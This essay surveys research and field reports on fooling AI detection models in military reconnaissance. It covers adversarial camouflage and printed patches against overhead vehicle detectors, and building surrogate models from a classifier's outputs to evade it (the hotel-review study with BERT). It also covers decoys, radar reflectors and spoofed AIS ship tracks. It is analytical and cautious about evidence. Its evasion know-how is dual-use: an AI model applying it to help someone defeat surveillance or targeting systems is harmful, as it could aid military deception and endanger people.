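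The results closest to overhead reconnaissance come from Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. They digitally repainted cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. Camouflage designed against Faster R-CNN cut the average precision of YOLOv8, a detector the camouflage had never been tuned against, from 95.4 to 19.3. Camouflage designed against another detector, ViTDet, cut Faster R-CNN's to 11.4, lower than the 22.9 from camouflage designed against Faster R-CNN itself. But the study used edited pictures, apart from a small test that projected patterns onto 3D-printed models. The method also makes cars resemble their surroundings or other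 things in the scene, so part of the effect may be ordinary camouflage that would work on almost any detector.

An opponent cannot always count on transfer. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that patches developed on low-resolution images usually do poorly on high-resolution ones. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) tested camouflage that makes a detector misplace a car instead of missing it. On other detectors the final error never exceeded 13 centimetres, so a precise false reading may be harder to transfer than a simple miss. The model's owner can also train it to resist patches. In *PBCAT* (2025), patches made against an ordinary Faster R-CNN almost stopped working on a version trained on images containing adversarial patterns.

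An opponent who practises on public models has a fair chance of fooling a secret one, but cannot tell beforehand whether a particular pattern will work. A commander who paints forty launchers in that pattern can find out whether it worked only from what the other side does next.

### What a hider can learn from explanations

Explanations could remove some of this guesswork. They exist to reveal what a model relies on, and a hider wants to know exactly that.

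In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested people trying to fool a model, though with text rather than images. Their models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for people. The 173 participants, recruited online, had three minutes to edit each review to make the model less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw the model's confidence change as they typed. On 20 practice reviews, some also saw explanations, shown as highlighted words. Nobody saw explanations on the ten test reviews, which were interspersed with the practice ones, so the test measured what people had learned about the model.

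One of the models was linear: it gave every word a fixed weight and added the weights up. Anyone who knows the weights can work out which words to change to fool it. If "family" counts towards "fake", deleting the word lowers that score by the same amount in any review of the same length. During practice, participants who could see the weights lowered the model's confidence by an average of 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for those who could not. In the test, the averages fell to 8.9 and 5.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but the range of uncertainty in their regression runs from slightly below zero to 6 points, so it is not certain that the benefit lasted.

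The other model, BERT, is a neural network in which the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Arora and colleagues tried two common local explanations, which apply to one input at a time. LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the score responds to each word as the input changes from a blank to the actual text. Neither helped people lower BERT's confidence in the test. People without explanations lowered it by 9.2 points, those who had practised with LIME by 6.1, and those who had practised with integrated gradients by 10.4. These differences could easily be due to chance.

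Another kind of explanation did help. The researchers ran BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews and trained a linear model to imitate its classifications. They then showed participants the linear model's word weights, along with the 20 words that counted most towards each classification. These participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points in the test and reversed its classification of 31.6 percent of the reviews, compared with 12.4 percent for people without explanations. The researchers needed only BERT's classifications to build the linear model, so an opponent who could collect enough of a detection model's outputs might do the same without seeing an official explanation.

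None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the verdicts, so a hider doesn't need to be able to predict a model to lower its score. But a missile launcher is harder to alter than a hotel review. An editor can delete the word "family" in a second, while an army that learns that a model relies on a launcher's length has to find a way to disguise it.

In *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, Schwegmann (2022) proposed using LIME and Grad-CAM, which produces saliency maps, to find out what an image classifier relies on and then design camouflage that disrupts it. He also wanted to test the designs on human observers and find the best compromise between hiding from people and hiding from machines. The published abstract gives no results, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

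### The price of secrecy

The obvious precaution is to keep a model's cues secret. This may only delay opponents, who can still practise on public models, imitate the secret one from its outputs, or watch which of their vehicles get hit. But a delay can still matter a great deal, because an opponent may need to hide something only briefly. In 1998, India needed to hide its preparations for nuclear tests for only a few weeks. An agency can also use the delay to retrain its model, which makes some of what opponents have learned out of date.

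A government that never reveals what it has seen protects its methods, but it also gives up the chance to use that intelligence to influence other governments. Jeremiah thought that the disclosures of 1995 had probably hurt American collection "a little bit", but he also believed the protest had averted a test. If he was right, the photograph delayed testing by 29 months.

The more serious harm is to the agency's own analysts. Clark argues that after the protest they should have recognised the risk of relying heavily on imagery, because India now knew what they looked for. They could at least have done so, since they knew which signs they used and could find out what Wisner had shown. An analyst with an opaque model doesn't know which signs it uses, and so can't tell whether a published detection has shown the opponent what to hide.

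An agency could give explanations to its analysts and still keep them from the enemy, although that is harder when a system has more than 100,000 users, as the Maven Smart System does. In the hotel experiment, a list of important words that applied to every review helped people fool BERT far more than explanations of individual verdicts did. An agency might therefore show many analysts why the model flagged a particular object, but restrict the general list of cues to a few people who look for deception. However, the individual explanations may have helped people so little because they described the model poorly, in which case similar explanations may not help analysts much either. People who saw LIME's highlights targeted the highlighted words, but their edits lowered BERT's confidence no more than the edits of people who saw no highlights.

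## Hiding from a detection model

An army that has some idea of what reveals its launchers can hide them from a detection model in three ways. It can keep them out of the image, make them look unlike the launchers in the training images, or cover them with an adversarial pattern.

### With and without computation

Whether an object is hidden depends on the sensor. Branches that hide a truck from a camera may not hide it from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from reflected microwaves and works at night and through vegetation. A hill can hide a truck from radar by blocking the beam. But the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, dismisses this as impractical because the hider does not control the direction the radar beam comes from.

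A detection model can miss a launcher in plain view if the launcher looks too different from the training pictures. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a detector trained only on everyday photographs. On undisguised cars photographed from aircraft, the detector's average precision was 0 out of 100. A version with further training on overhead pictures of cars reached 45 on the same test. A hider can create the same mismatch by adding branches, odd paint or a false superstructure to a vehicle. The hider needs no access to the model but has to guess how much change is enough, and the model's owner can photograph the disguise and add it to the training pictures.

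An adversarial pattern can hide a vehicle without covering much of it. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) reports that patches covering only part of an aeroplane hid the whole aeroplane from a detector. Random-noise patches of a similar size were much less effective, so covering part of the aeroplane does not fully explain the result. The test used patches pasted into aerial photographs with software, not printed patches.

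### One pattern for many views

Because the hider does not know where the camera will be or in what light, software designs a pattern for many views at once. If *s*(*P*, *v*) is the score of a vehicle carrying pattern *P* in view *v*, the software looks for the *P* that gives the lowest average over *N* views:

(*s*(*P*, *v*₁) + *s*(*P*, *v*₂) + … + *s*(*P*, *v*ₙ)) / *N*

Suppose a bare truck scores 0.9 in each of ten views. One pattern cuts the score to 0.1 in a single view and does nothing in the other nine, for an average of 0.82. A second pattern cuts it to 0.4 in all ten. The software selects the second pattern because its average is lower, and at a threshold of 0.5 this pattern hides the truck in ten views instead of one.

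A pattern is less effective when it has to work everywhere. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this in simulation in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their target was a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. They computed a separate pattern for each of 24 overhead images, using only printable colours. All 24 succeeded, meaning that the area the model marked no longer matched the vehicle well enough to count as finding it. A single pattern meant for every vehicle, height and position succeeded in 10 of the 24 images. The comparison somewhat favours the single-image patterns, because they did not have to withstand simulated printing and changes of light. However, they are impractical, because an army cannot repaint a truck for each photograph.

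### Printed patterns seen from the air

Most studies paste patterns into existing pictures and leave printing to future work. Shrestha and colleagues designed their pattern around physical limits. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were 46 percent less saturated than those specified in the software. They kept the pattern to a two-metre square so that it would fit on a flat part of a vehicle. They also allowed for the detail that a camera loses with height. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and any detail smaller than a pixel is blurred.

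The decals were tested on 2,534 rendered views of a box truck and two pickups, from heights of 19 to 63 metres. An ordinary design of the same size served as a control, to show how much of the effect came from having anything at all on the roof.

The computed decals made the four detectors in the test, which return boxes, miss only 3 to 7 percent of the vehicles they would otherwise have found. The ordinary design did nearly as well, with the computed pattern adding at most 2.6 percentage points. Poor transfer cannot fully explain these small effects, because the software had designed the decals against one of the four detectors. The computed pattern's effect on the segmentation models varied widely, adding 60 percentage points on one and less than 2 on another.

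The decals' success against the segmentation model that the software designed them to fool depended mostly on the camera's position. From almost directly overhead, they worked in 69 percent of views at 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres, 7 percent at 40 to 50 metres and 4 percent above 50 metres. Over all heights, they worked in 29 percent of views within 10 degrees of the vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Light mattered less, as the decals worked in 17 percent of views in the morning, 12 percent at midday and 11 percent in the evening. The decline with height is clear, but the percentages are rough because each height band holds only 55 to 68 views of the same three vehicles.

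For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without its decal, from distances that made it look as large as a real one would from the air. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. The test was too small to show whether printing weakened the pattern, because the success rate in simulation was only about 12 percent. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen with probability 0.879²¹, or about 7 percent. The real probability is higher, because the pairs came from only seven camera positions and were not independent. The only success came from a closer photograph, equivalent to a height below 19 metres, where the detection model's confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.36.

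Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much larger effects on YOLOv3, an older detector. When they pasted a computed pattern onto car roofs in overhead pictures, average precision fell from 56 to 6. But a random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20, so covering the roof with almost any pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost. They attribute the drop mainly to the computed pattern. Their other measure supports this better, since the computed pattern cut the detector's scores by an average of 73 percent, compared with 29 percent for the random one.

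Woo and Lee also report eleven measurements of printed patterns. All eleven come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), so they do not independently confirm that paper's results.

Du and colleagues tested full-size patterns with real cars. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. One pattern, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof. Another was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. The table shows how much each pattern lowered YOLOv3's score.

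| Pattern and place | Random pattern, pasted in | Computed pattern, pasted in | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street, 40 m | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Strips, street, 40 m | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, car park, 60 m | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the roof pattern worked about as well in print as on screen, in sun and shade and on parked and moving cars. The strips beside the car lost much of their effect in print. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement matter more for a pattern beside the car than for one that moves with it. In the car park, the result depended heavily on the car. One car kept three-quarters of its score, so if it had scored 0.9 without the pattern, it would have scored about 0.67 with it, enough to cause an alert at a threshold of 0.5.

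These are the best results for printed patterns on real vehicles in this group of studies, but the conditions favoured the hider. Du and colleagues had complete knowledge of the detector, used three cars, and designed the patterns using hundreds of pictures of the same street and the same car park. They also did not print random patterns for comparison, so some of the effect may have come from covering the roof rather than from the patterns' design.

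### RAND's desert test

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, ran a harder test on a property in the Californian desert. They fixed printed patterns to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patterns had worked well when software pasted them into pictures, including pictures of the same desert. In the drone footage, the researchers found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended. Close-up phone pictures of the patterns still produced false detections, so printing had not ruined them.

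Zhang and colleagues appear to describe the same test and report a small effect. Up to about 100 feet, the patterns made the models draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as an effect, since Hartnett and colleagues were looking for false detections inside the pattern and for nearby objects that the models missed.

Size is the most likely reason for the failure. In the satellite images used to design one of the patterns, each pixel covered 30 centimetres, so a pattern 160 pixels wide would have covered 48 metres of ground. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide. Even on screen, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect. Hartnett and colleagues varied the size during design for only one pattern, and doing so did not help. The test is therefore weak evidence about patterns designed from the start for the size of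 a vehicle. Du and colleagues designed theirs that way, and the printed patterns lowered detection scores when viewed from 130 and 200 feet.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a hider would need patterns at least the size of football fields to fool cameras at the distances that matter in war. Judged on size alone, that seems too pessimistic. A net over a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide would fill 40 by 10 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, which leaves room for a coarse pattern. But the two-metre decal of Shrestha and colleagues would be less than 7 pixels wide. No one in these studies photographed a printed pattern from a satellite.

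Video makes hiding even harder. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames would let the model find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, since a camera takes roughly 30 frames a second. This assumes that the failures are spread evenly, but successive frames look much alike, so a pattern may instead work for a minute and then fail for several seconds. A satellite that takes one picture gives the model only one chance to find the vehicle.

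RAND also simulated a way of hiding vehicles from a model that detects them in SAR images. A corner reflector is a cheap three-sided piece of metal that bounces radar straight back and appears as a bright spot. Adding the reflection of a one-foot-wide reflector to the centre of each vehicle cut the model's average precision from 57 to 32. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised it back to 56. The bright spot would also attract attention, and simple software can find it without machine learning.

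RAND's main conclusion was that adversarial patterns threaten military systems less than the academic literature implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and hiders often have cheaper methods that work better. Research from 2026 has not overturned that conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues, who accounted for printing and size, found almost no effect on detectors beyond that of an ordinary decal. Hartnett and colleagues go too far in claiming that printed patterns are "entirely ineffective", given what Du and colleagues measured from a tenth floor. Such patterns remain a plausible threat to detection from a low-flying drone over a place the hider knows well.

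### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

In June 2026, pictures on social media showed Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for Radio Free Europe, compares the stripes to the dazzle paint that navies used in the First World War to try to mislead submarine crews about a ship's course. The trucks were using roads in Russian-held parts of Ukraine, where AI-equipped Ukrainian drones were hunting them.

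The usual explanation of the stripes' purpose comes from outside observers. Novinky's *Rusové bojují proti ukrajinským dronům kamufláží à la zebra*, a Czech news report, cites the defence news site The War Zone as saying that the stripes are meant to protect vehicles from AI-driven drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer resemble the model's training pictures. He expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. If this explanation is right, a soldier could paint the stripes by hand without computing anything.

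Many others doubt the tactic because human operators still take part in the key decisions, according to the Croatian newspaper report *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* (Novak, 2026). An operator watching live video can recognise a striped truck as a truck.

Both sides argue from what the paint should do, and neither offers a measurement. Measuring its effect would require, for example, comparing the share of striped trucks that drones hit with the share of plain trucks hit on the same roads in the same weeks. Even that comparison might mislead if the Russians painted the trucks that took the most dangerous routes.

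In an older case, satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels air base. Some observers thought they were improvised protection against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aeroplane's wings make the aeroplane difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise. Her statement is an expert official's view of how such models behave, and it does not establish what the Russians intended or whether any weapon missed a bomber because of the tyres.

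Both tricks are cheap and require no knowledge of a particular model. This fits RAND's expectation that hiders would find simpler methods than adversarial patterns, but that is not evidence that the simpler methods work.

### Patterns that stand out

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one model may be easy for another model to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tested this with 24 patterns pasted onto cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures. He measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on bare vehicles and an average of 0.38 on patterned ones. A second model, trained to find the patterns, scored 0.68. On average, the patterns were easier to find than bare vehicles, and an agency could run both models side by side.

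The pattern finder missed two black-and-white patterns, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, though they cut the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suspected that they looked too different from the ten patterns he had used to train the finder. The defender therefore still has the same problem, since a model trained to find patterns can also miss one unlike its training examples.

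Newer patterns are less conspicuous. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes patterns made of angular patches in ordinary camouflage colours. The software keeps the colours fixed and moves only the points that determine the shapes. In rendered images of people, clothes in one of these patterns lowered a detector's average precision to 26, compared with 70 for similar camouflage with randomly placed shapes. The images were not overhead views, and nobody printed the patterns. Changing the colours removed most of the effect, so faded or badly mixed dye might do the same. The result still weakens Van Etten's objection, because a search for strange patterns would have to distinguish these from ordinary camouflage.

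Patterns can also be noticed because they cause alerts. Hartnett and colleagues designed patterns that produced many false detections inside the pattern, at least on screen. A vehicle with one on its roof would have caused several alerts in the same place instead of one, and a person checking them would have found the vehicle.

Van Etten tested no human viewers, but a person would probably notice zebra stripes on a truck, or a square of coloured noise on its roof, more quickly than plain green paint. That helps analysts only if somebody looks at the image. In the future system that Zhang and colleagues imagine, people review what the model has flagged, so they would not be shown a truck that its pattern had hidden from the model. The people who checked the candidates on the Chinese coast could have come across such a truck only if it had been parked beside something the model flagged.

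## Decoys, spoofed signals and fabricated images

An army can withhold evidence by hiding its launchers. It can also supply false evidence by placing a decoy in the scene, sending a spoofed signal to the sensor, or adding a fabricated file to the database that feeds the model.

### Where false evidence enters

Suppose an army parks an inflatable launcher beside a road and a satellite photographs it. The pixels are much like those in the model's training pictures, and the model returns a box with a score of 0.93. A saliency map would probably mark the same tubes and wheels as on a real launcher, because the dummy has them too. The photograph accurately shows an object shaped like a launcher, and the analyst's only mistake is to conclude that it can fire.

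Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system for preventing collisions. The position comes from a GPS receiver, which calculates it from the timing of satellite signals. A nearby transmitter can override those signals with stronger false ones, so that the ship broadcasts the wrong position in an otherwise ordinary message. A model that tracks shipping then reads the message correctly but puts the ship in the wrong place.

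People who monitor radio traffic have the same problem. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes a false radio call he made in January 2025 from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. He pretended to be in a trench and asked for help, knowing the Russians were listening. They understood the call correctly, and two minutes later a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The Ukrainians then knew that the Russians held the bunker.

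A forged file skips the sensor altogether. Someone makes a satellite image with software, or generates a ship's track on a computer, and gets it into the database. If the image shows a missile silo and the model detects a missile silo, the model has read the image correctly, though no satellite ever took it. (An opponent with this kind of access might also corrupt the training data, which changes the model itself.)

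Where a fake is introduced determines which check would expose it. A radar image may show that a decoy launcher is hollow, and a photograph of the sea may show that there is no ship where a spoofed signal places one. For a forged image, the quickest check may be to ask the satellite's operator whether it took the picture.

### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to stop Serbian attacks on the Albanians of Kosovo. To avoid air defences, its pilots mostly stayed at medium altitude, often around 15,000 feet, where it is hard to tell a tank from a truck or a dummy. One pilot recalled in NDU Press (2019) that decoys multiplied as the war went on and the Serbs adapted. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, in The Independent, reports that a journalist who toured 400 miles of heavily bombed territory just after the war saw little damage to Serbian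 military equipment.

American officials and NATO published different totals for the armour and guns their aircraft had hit in Kosovo. In May 2000 *Newsweek* published far lower totals from a survey on the ground. The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* summarised those figures.

| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
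| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO and *Newsweek* counted different things. NATO's 93 "tanks" include self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, and vehicles that were only damaged. *Newsweek* counted wrecks still on the ground weeks later. The British government said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2000) that physical evidence existed for 26 of the 93 (14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns) and for 12 of the 153 personnel carriers.

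NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, 26 had left wrecks, other sources supported another 67, 19 were duplicate reports, and nine had hit decoys. Nobody could confirm the remaining 60.

Nine is therefore a minimum. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the total would be 69, or 38 percent of the reports instead of 5 percent. Some of the 67 may have hit decoys too.

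The dispute centres on those 67. Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) contains an exchange about them between John Barry, who had co-written the *Newsweek* article, and Stephen Aubin, who had attacked it in the magazine. Aubin argued that the Serbs had taken the missing wrecks away. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* reports that the freshest site was four weeks old when the surveyors arrived, which gave them time to do so. General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, had also shown video of Serbian transporters hauling out vehicles under tarpaulins. Barry replied that the surveyors had found no drag marks and no debris in the craters, and that the Serbs might tow away a damaged tank but would not clear the debris from every crater.

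Barry also questioned what NATO had accepted as proof. For 55 percent of the strikes NATO validated, across all target types, only one other source supported the pilot's report. In just over four in ten of those cases, or more than a fifth of all validated strikes, that source was a flash recorded by an infrared satellite. A flash shows that a bomb exploded, but would look much the same whether the bomb hit a tank or a wooden dummy. Aubin answered that the second source in these cases had been strong enough to remove all doubt, but did not explain how a flash could identify a target.

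Outsiders cannot settle the matter because only people with a security clearance can read the two underlying reports, according to Aubin. The Serbian figures are no more reliable, since General Pavkovic claimed his Third Army lost seven tanks, half the number of tank wrecks that NATO's surveyors found.

The shortage of wrecks does not prove that the decoys worked, because Serbian units also hid in woods and villages, and cloud covered Kosovo for much of the war. But the case shows how hard it is to learn afterwards how often decoys succeeded, even with surveyors on the ground. Anyone testing a detection model on these 181 reports would not know the right answer for a third of them.

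### Decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia buys inflatable aircraft and tanks from Chinese factories for as little as a few hundred dollars, and that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. Ukrainian forces also build dummies from plywood, according to *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (24 Канал, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a story in *The Telegraph*.

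The scale of the Russian purchases is uncertain. Trade data in that story show imports from China worth at least $120 million since February 2022 under a customs code that makers of inflatables use, but the code also covers swimming pools and sports equipment. At $500 each, $120 million would buy 240,000 decoys. That seems far too many, so either most decoys cost much more or some of the money was spent on other goods.

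Accounts of decoys in action usually come from one side. In September 2026, a Russian battalion's chief of staff, call sign Irgiz, said that his unit had driven into Kostiantynivka with camouflaged mannequins on its armoured vehicles, and that Ukrainian guns had given away their positions by opening fire. Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026) is based on a story in the Russian army's newspaper and gives no figure for the guns found.

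In November, mannequins in military gear appeared beside roads in Russian-held territory, posed as mobile teams that shoot down drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) credits the footage to Exilenova+, a Telegram channel whose analysts thought the figures were probably meant to fool AI-powered drones that pick their own targets. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, як армія рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) credits the footage to a pro-Russian channel instead. The mannequins' purpose is a guess, and neither report describes how any drone reacted to them.

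Ukraine's 42nd Brigade gives the clearest description of a decoy protecting a real weapon, in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published on 2 December. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon. The Russians leave a dummy Kozerog launcher where it is easy to find, and hide the working weapon nearby, hoping that the operators will stop searching once they find the dummy. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a second case, in which Russian troops camouflaged a wrecked tank to look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter close by.

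This trick relies on people ending a search once they have found a plausible answer. A detection model, however, scores every square of the image regardless of what it has found in neighboring squares. It would flag the dummy, and it would also flag the working launcher if the camouflage was poor enough. With good camouflage, the analyst would get a single alert, for the dummy, which would seem to explain the launch site.

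Putting the dummy so close to the real weapon is also a risk for the deceiver. Once the Ukrainians understood the trick, they knew to look for the weapon near the dummy. However, the brigade could report only the decoys it had recognised, so its account does not show how many others it had attacked or taken for real.

Some decoys imitate sound. In December 2024, before an attack near Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Ground robots and drones carried out the attack, and no soldier crossed the line, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). Ryan and Singer draw partly on visits to Ukrainian forces, and they do not say how much the voices contributed.

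### Matching more than one sensor

An inflatable tank with good paint can look real in a photograph. But radar responds to material and structure, and a plain plastic skin lets most microwaves through, so the decoy may appear as a faint smudge in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image.

Making it brighter is cheap. The strength of a radar echo is usually expressed as an area, σ. For a corner reflector made of three metal triangles, facing the radar,

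σ = 4π*a*⁴ / 3*λ*²

where *a* is the length of the edges that meet in the corner and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. With edges of 30 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, σ is about 38 square metres. A metal ball would have to be 7 metres across to give as strong an echo.

A detailed radar image of a tank shows separate echoes from the turret, gun barrel and wheels. Their spacing depends on the tank's dimensions, and the pattern changes with the direction of the beam. To reproduce the pattern from several directions, the deceiver needs a metal structure with roughly the right shape, which will be heavier than a balloon, slower to build and harder to move.

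Infrared cameras detect heat. A steel hull that has stood in the sun stays warm for hours after dusk, while a decoy's thin plastic skin soon cools to air temperature. A running engine is harder to imitate than a warm hull. To keep two square metres of a decoy's rear deck at 40°C on a 10°C night, a heated panel must replace about 325 watts lost by radiation and, in a light breeze, perhaps another 600 lost to the air. A car battery, which holds about 700 watt-hours, would power it for about 45 minutes. The heater costs little, but someone has to keep supplying power and hide the generator.

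A decoy also has to remain convincing across repeated images. Real launchers leave, come back, make tracks and need fuel. Anyone who compares the pictures will grow suspicious of a dummy that stands on unmarked grass for three weeks, but a model that scores each picture separately doesn't compare them. To keep up the pretence, people have to move the dummy at night and drive a real vehicle around it, which requires daily work and exposes them to the same surveillance.

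*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that the newest inflatable decoys in Ukraine imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. This claim comes from a news report, not a test, and a model that costs a few hundred dollars is unlikely to include heating, transmitters and a structure that looks convincing on radar.

A deceiver can avoid most of the cost of a decoy by making it fool only the sensor that the other side is relying on at the time. Russia launches unarmed drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, among its armed ones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, so that it looks enough like an armed drone on radar for air defences to treat it as a threat. Maurin puts the price of these decoys below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for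 a Western interceptor missile, and cites media reports that they made up half of the swarms.

Maurin has a commercial interest in the subject because he founded a company that develops decoys. But he makes clear that he has seen deception work on people and is only proposing that it would work on automated classifiers. He expects a false signature to work best when it is new.

### The Danish exercise of June 2026

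The Danish armed forces and the satellite company ICEYE tested decoys against radar satellites in June 2026. Some of the decoys were metal, built to return the same echoes as real equipment. The public account, *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, is ICEYE's own.

ICEYE attributes its ability to tell decoys from real targets to image quality, repeated passes with the beam at different angles, and recognition software that can pick up small differences in a radar image. Different angles should help because a metal frame may give the right pattern of echoes from the south but the wrong one from the west. An agency that buys a single image cannot make that comparison.

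The account gives no detection rates. It omits how many decoys and real vehicles took part, how many of each the software or the analysts identified correctly, and whether the analysts knew that decoys were present. Major General Jan Dam, who commands Denmark's air and space force, said that ICEYE had shown that radar can distinguish targets day and night. This is the favourable opinion of a customer who attended the exercise, and ICEYE sells both the images and the recognition software. Although the exercise provides very little evidence about how often metal decoys work, it is good evidence that a European military takes them seriously.

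The trial gave ICEYE data to refine its recognition models and the Danes data to improve their concealment. An opponent could run a similar trial by buying commercial radar images of its own dummies.

### False ship positions

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing to the naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, but a live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odesa. On 23 June the destroyer did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* warns that somebody could use a forged track to justify an attack.

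The organisation's analysts had begun with nine tracks of Swedish warships that the Swedish navy confirmed were false. Their messages shared a pattern that genuine broadcasts lacked, and the analysts searched the worldwide data for it. Nearly 100 warships had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021. For 15 of them, satellite images covered the suspect position at the right time, and none showed a ship there. Images taken when the same vessels were broadcasting normally all showed a ship at the broadcast position. In one case, false tracks put the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships off the Irish coast, where the satellite image showed none of them.

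No ship appears to have broadcast these positions. Global Fishing Watch suspects that a simulator produced them but does not know how they got into the data, so they are probably better classed as forged files than as false signals. The match with the images is convincing for this set of forgeries, but another forger's software might leave a different pattern, or none. The article also reports that only stations on land, never satellites, had received the false positions, a flaw that a future forger could read about and fix.

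The largest recent study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), searched the reports of over 367,000 vessels for a different kind of falsehood, in places where someone had interfered with GPS across a whole area. Its software predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. A ship making 15 knots, for example, should be 1.4 kilometres further on after three minutes. The software marks a report as implausible if the position is on land or more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, or if the speed is above 60 knots. It records an episode only when at least 70 percent of a ship's reports in half an hour are implausible, and then looks for places where many ships have episodes at once.

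Raymaker and colleagues found 31 such places in data from late November 2024 to early February 2025, and at least 22 of them showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, exactly where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after its GPS position went wrong.

Requiring many ships to show position errors at the same time filters out faulty transponders, but it also excludes a single ship that deliberately broadcasts a false position. The tanker New Sunrise was doing this in February 2025, according to *Tanker Falsifies and Disables AIS Tracking To Hide Entries Into Russian Ports* (Franklin, 2025). A smooth invented track like HMS Defender's would probably also pass the motion test, because the ship appears to move between positions at a normal speed.

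False alarms are also a problem. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a prototype that searches AIS data for the same kind of interference, finds recurring patterns around Kaliningrad but also flags events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be ordinary data faults. AIS data alone cannot show who was responsible.

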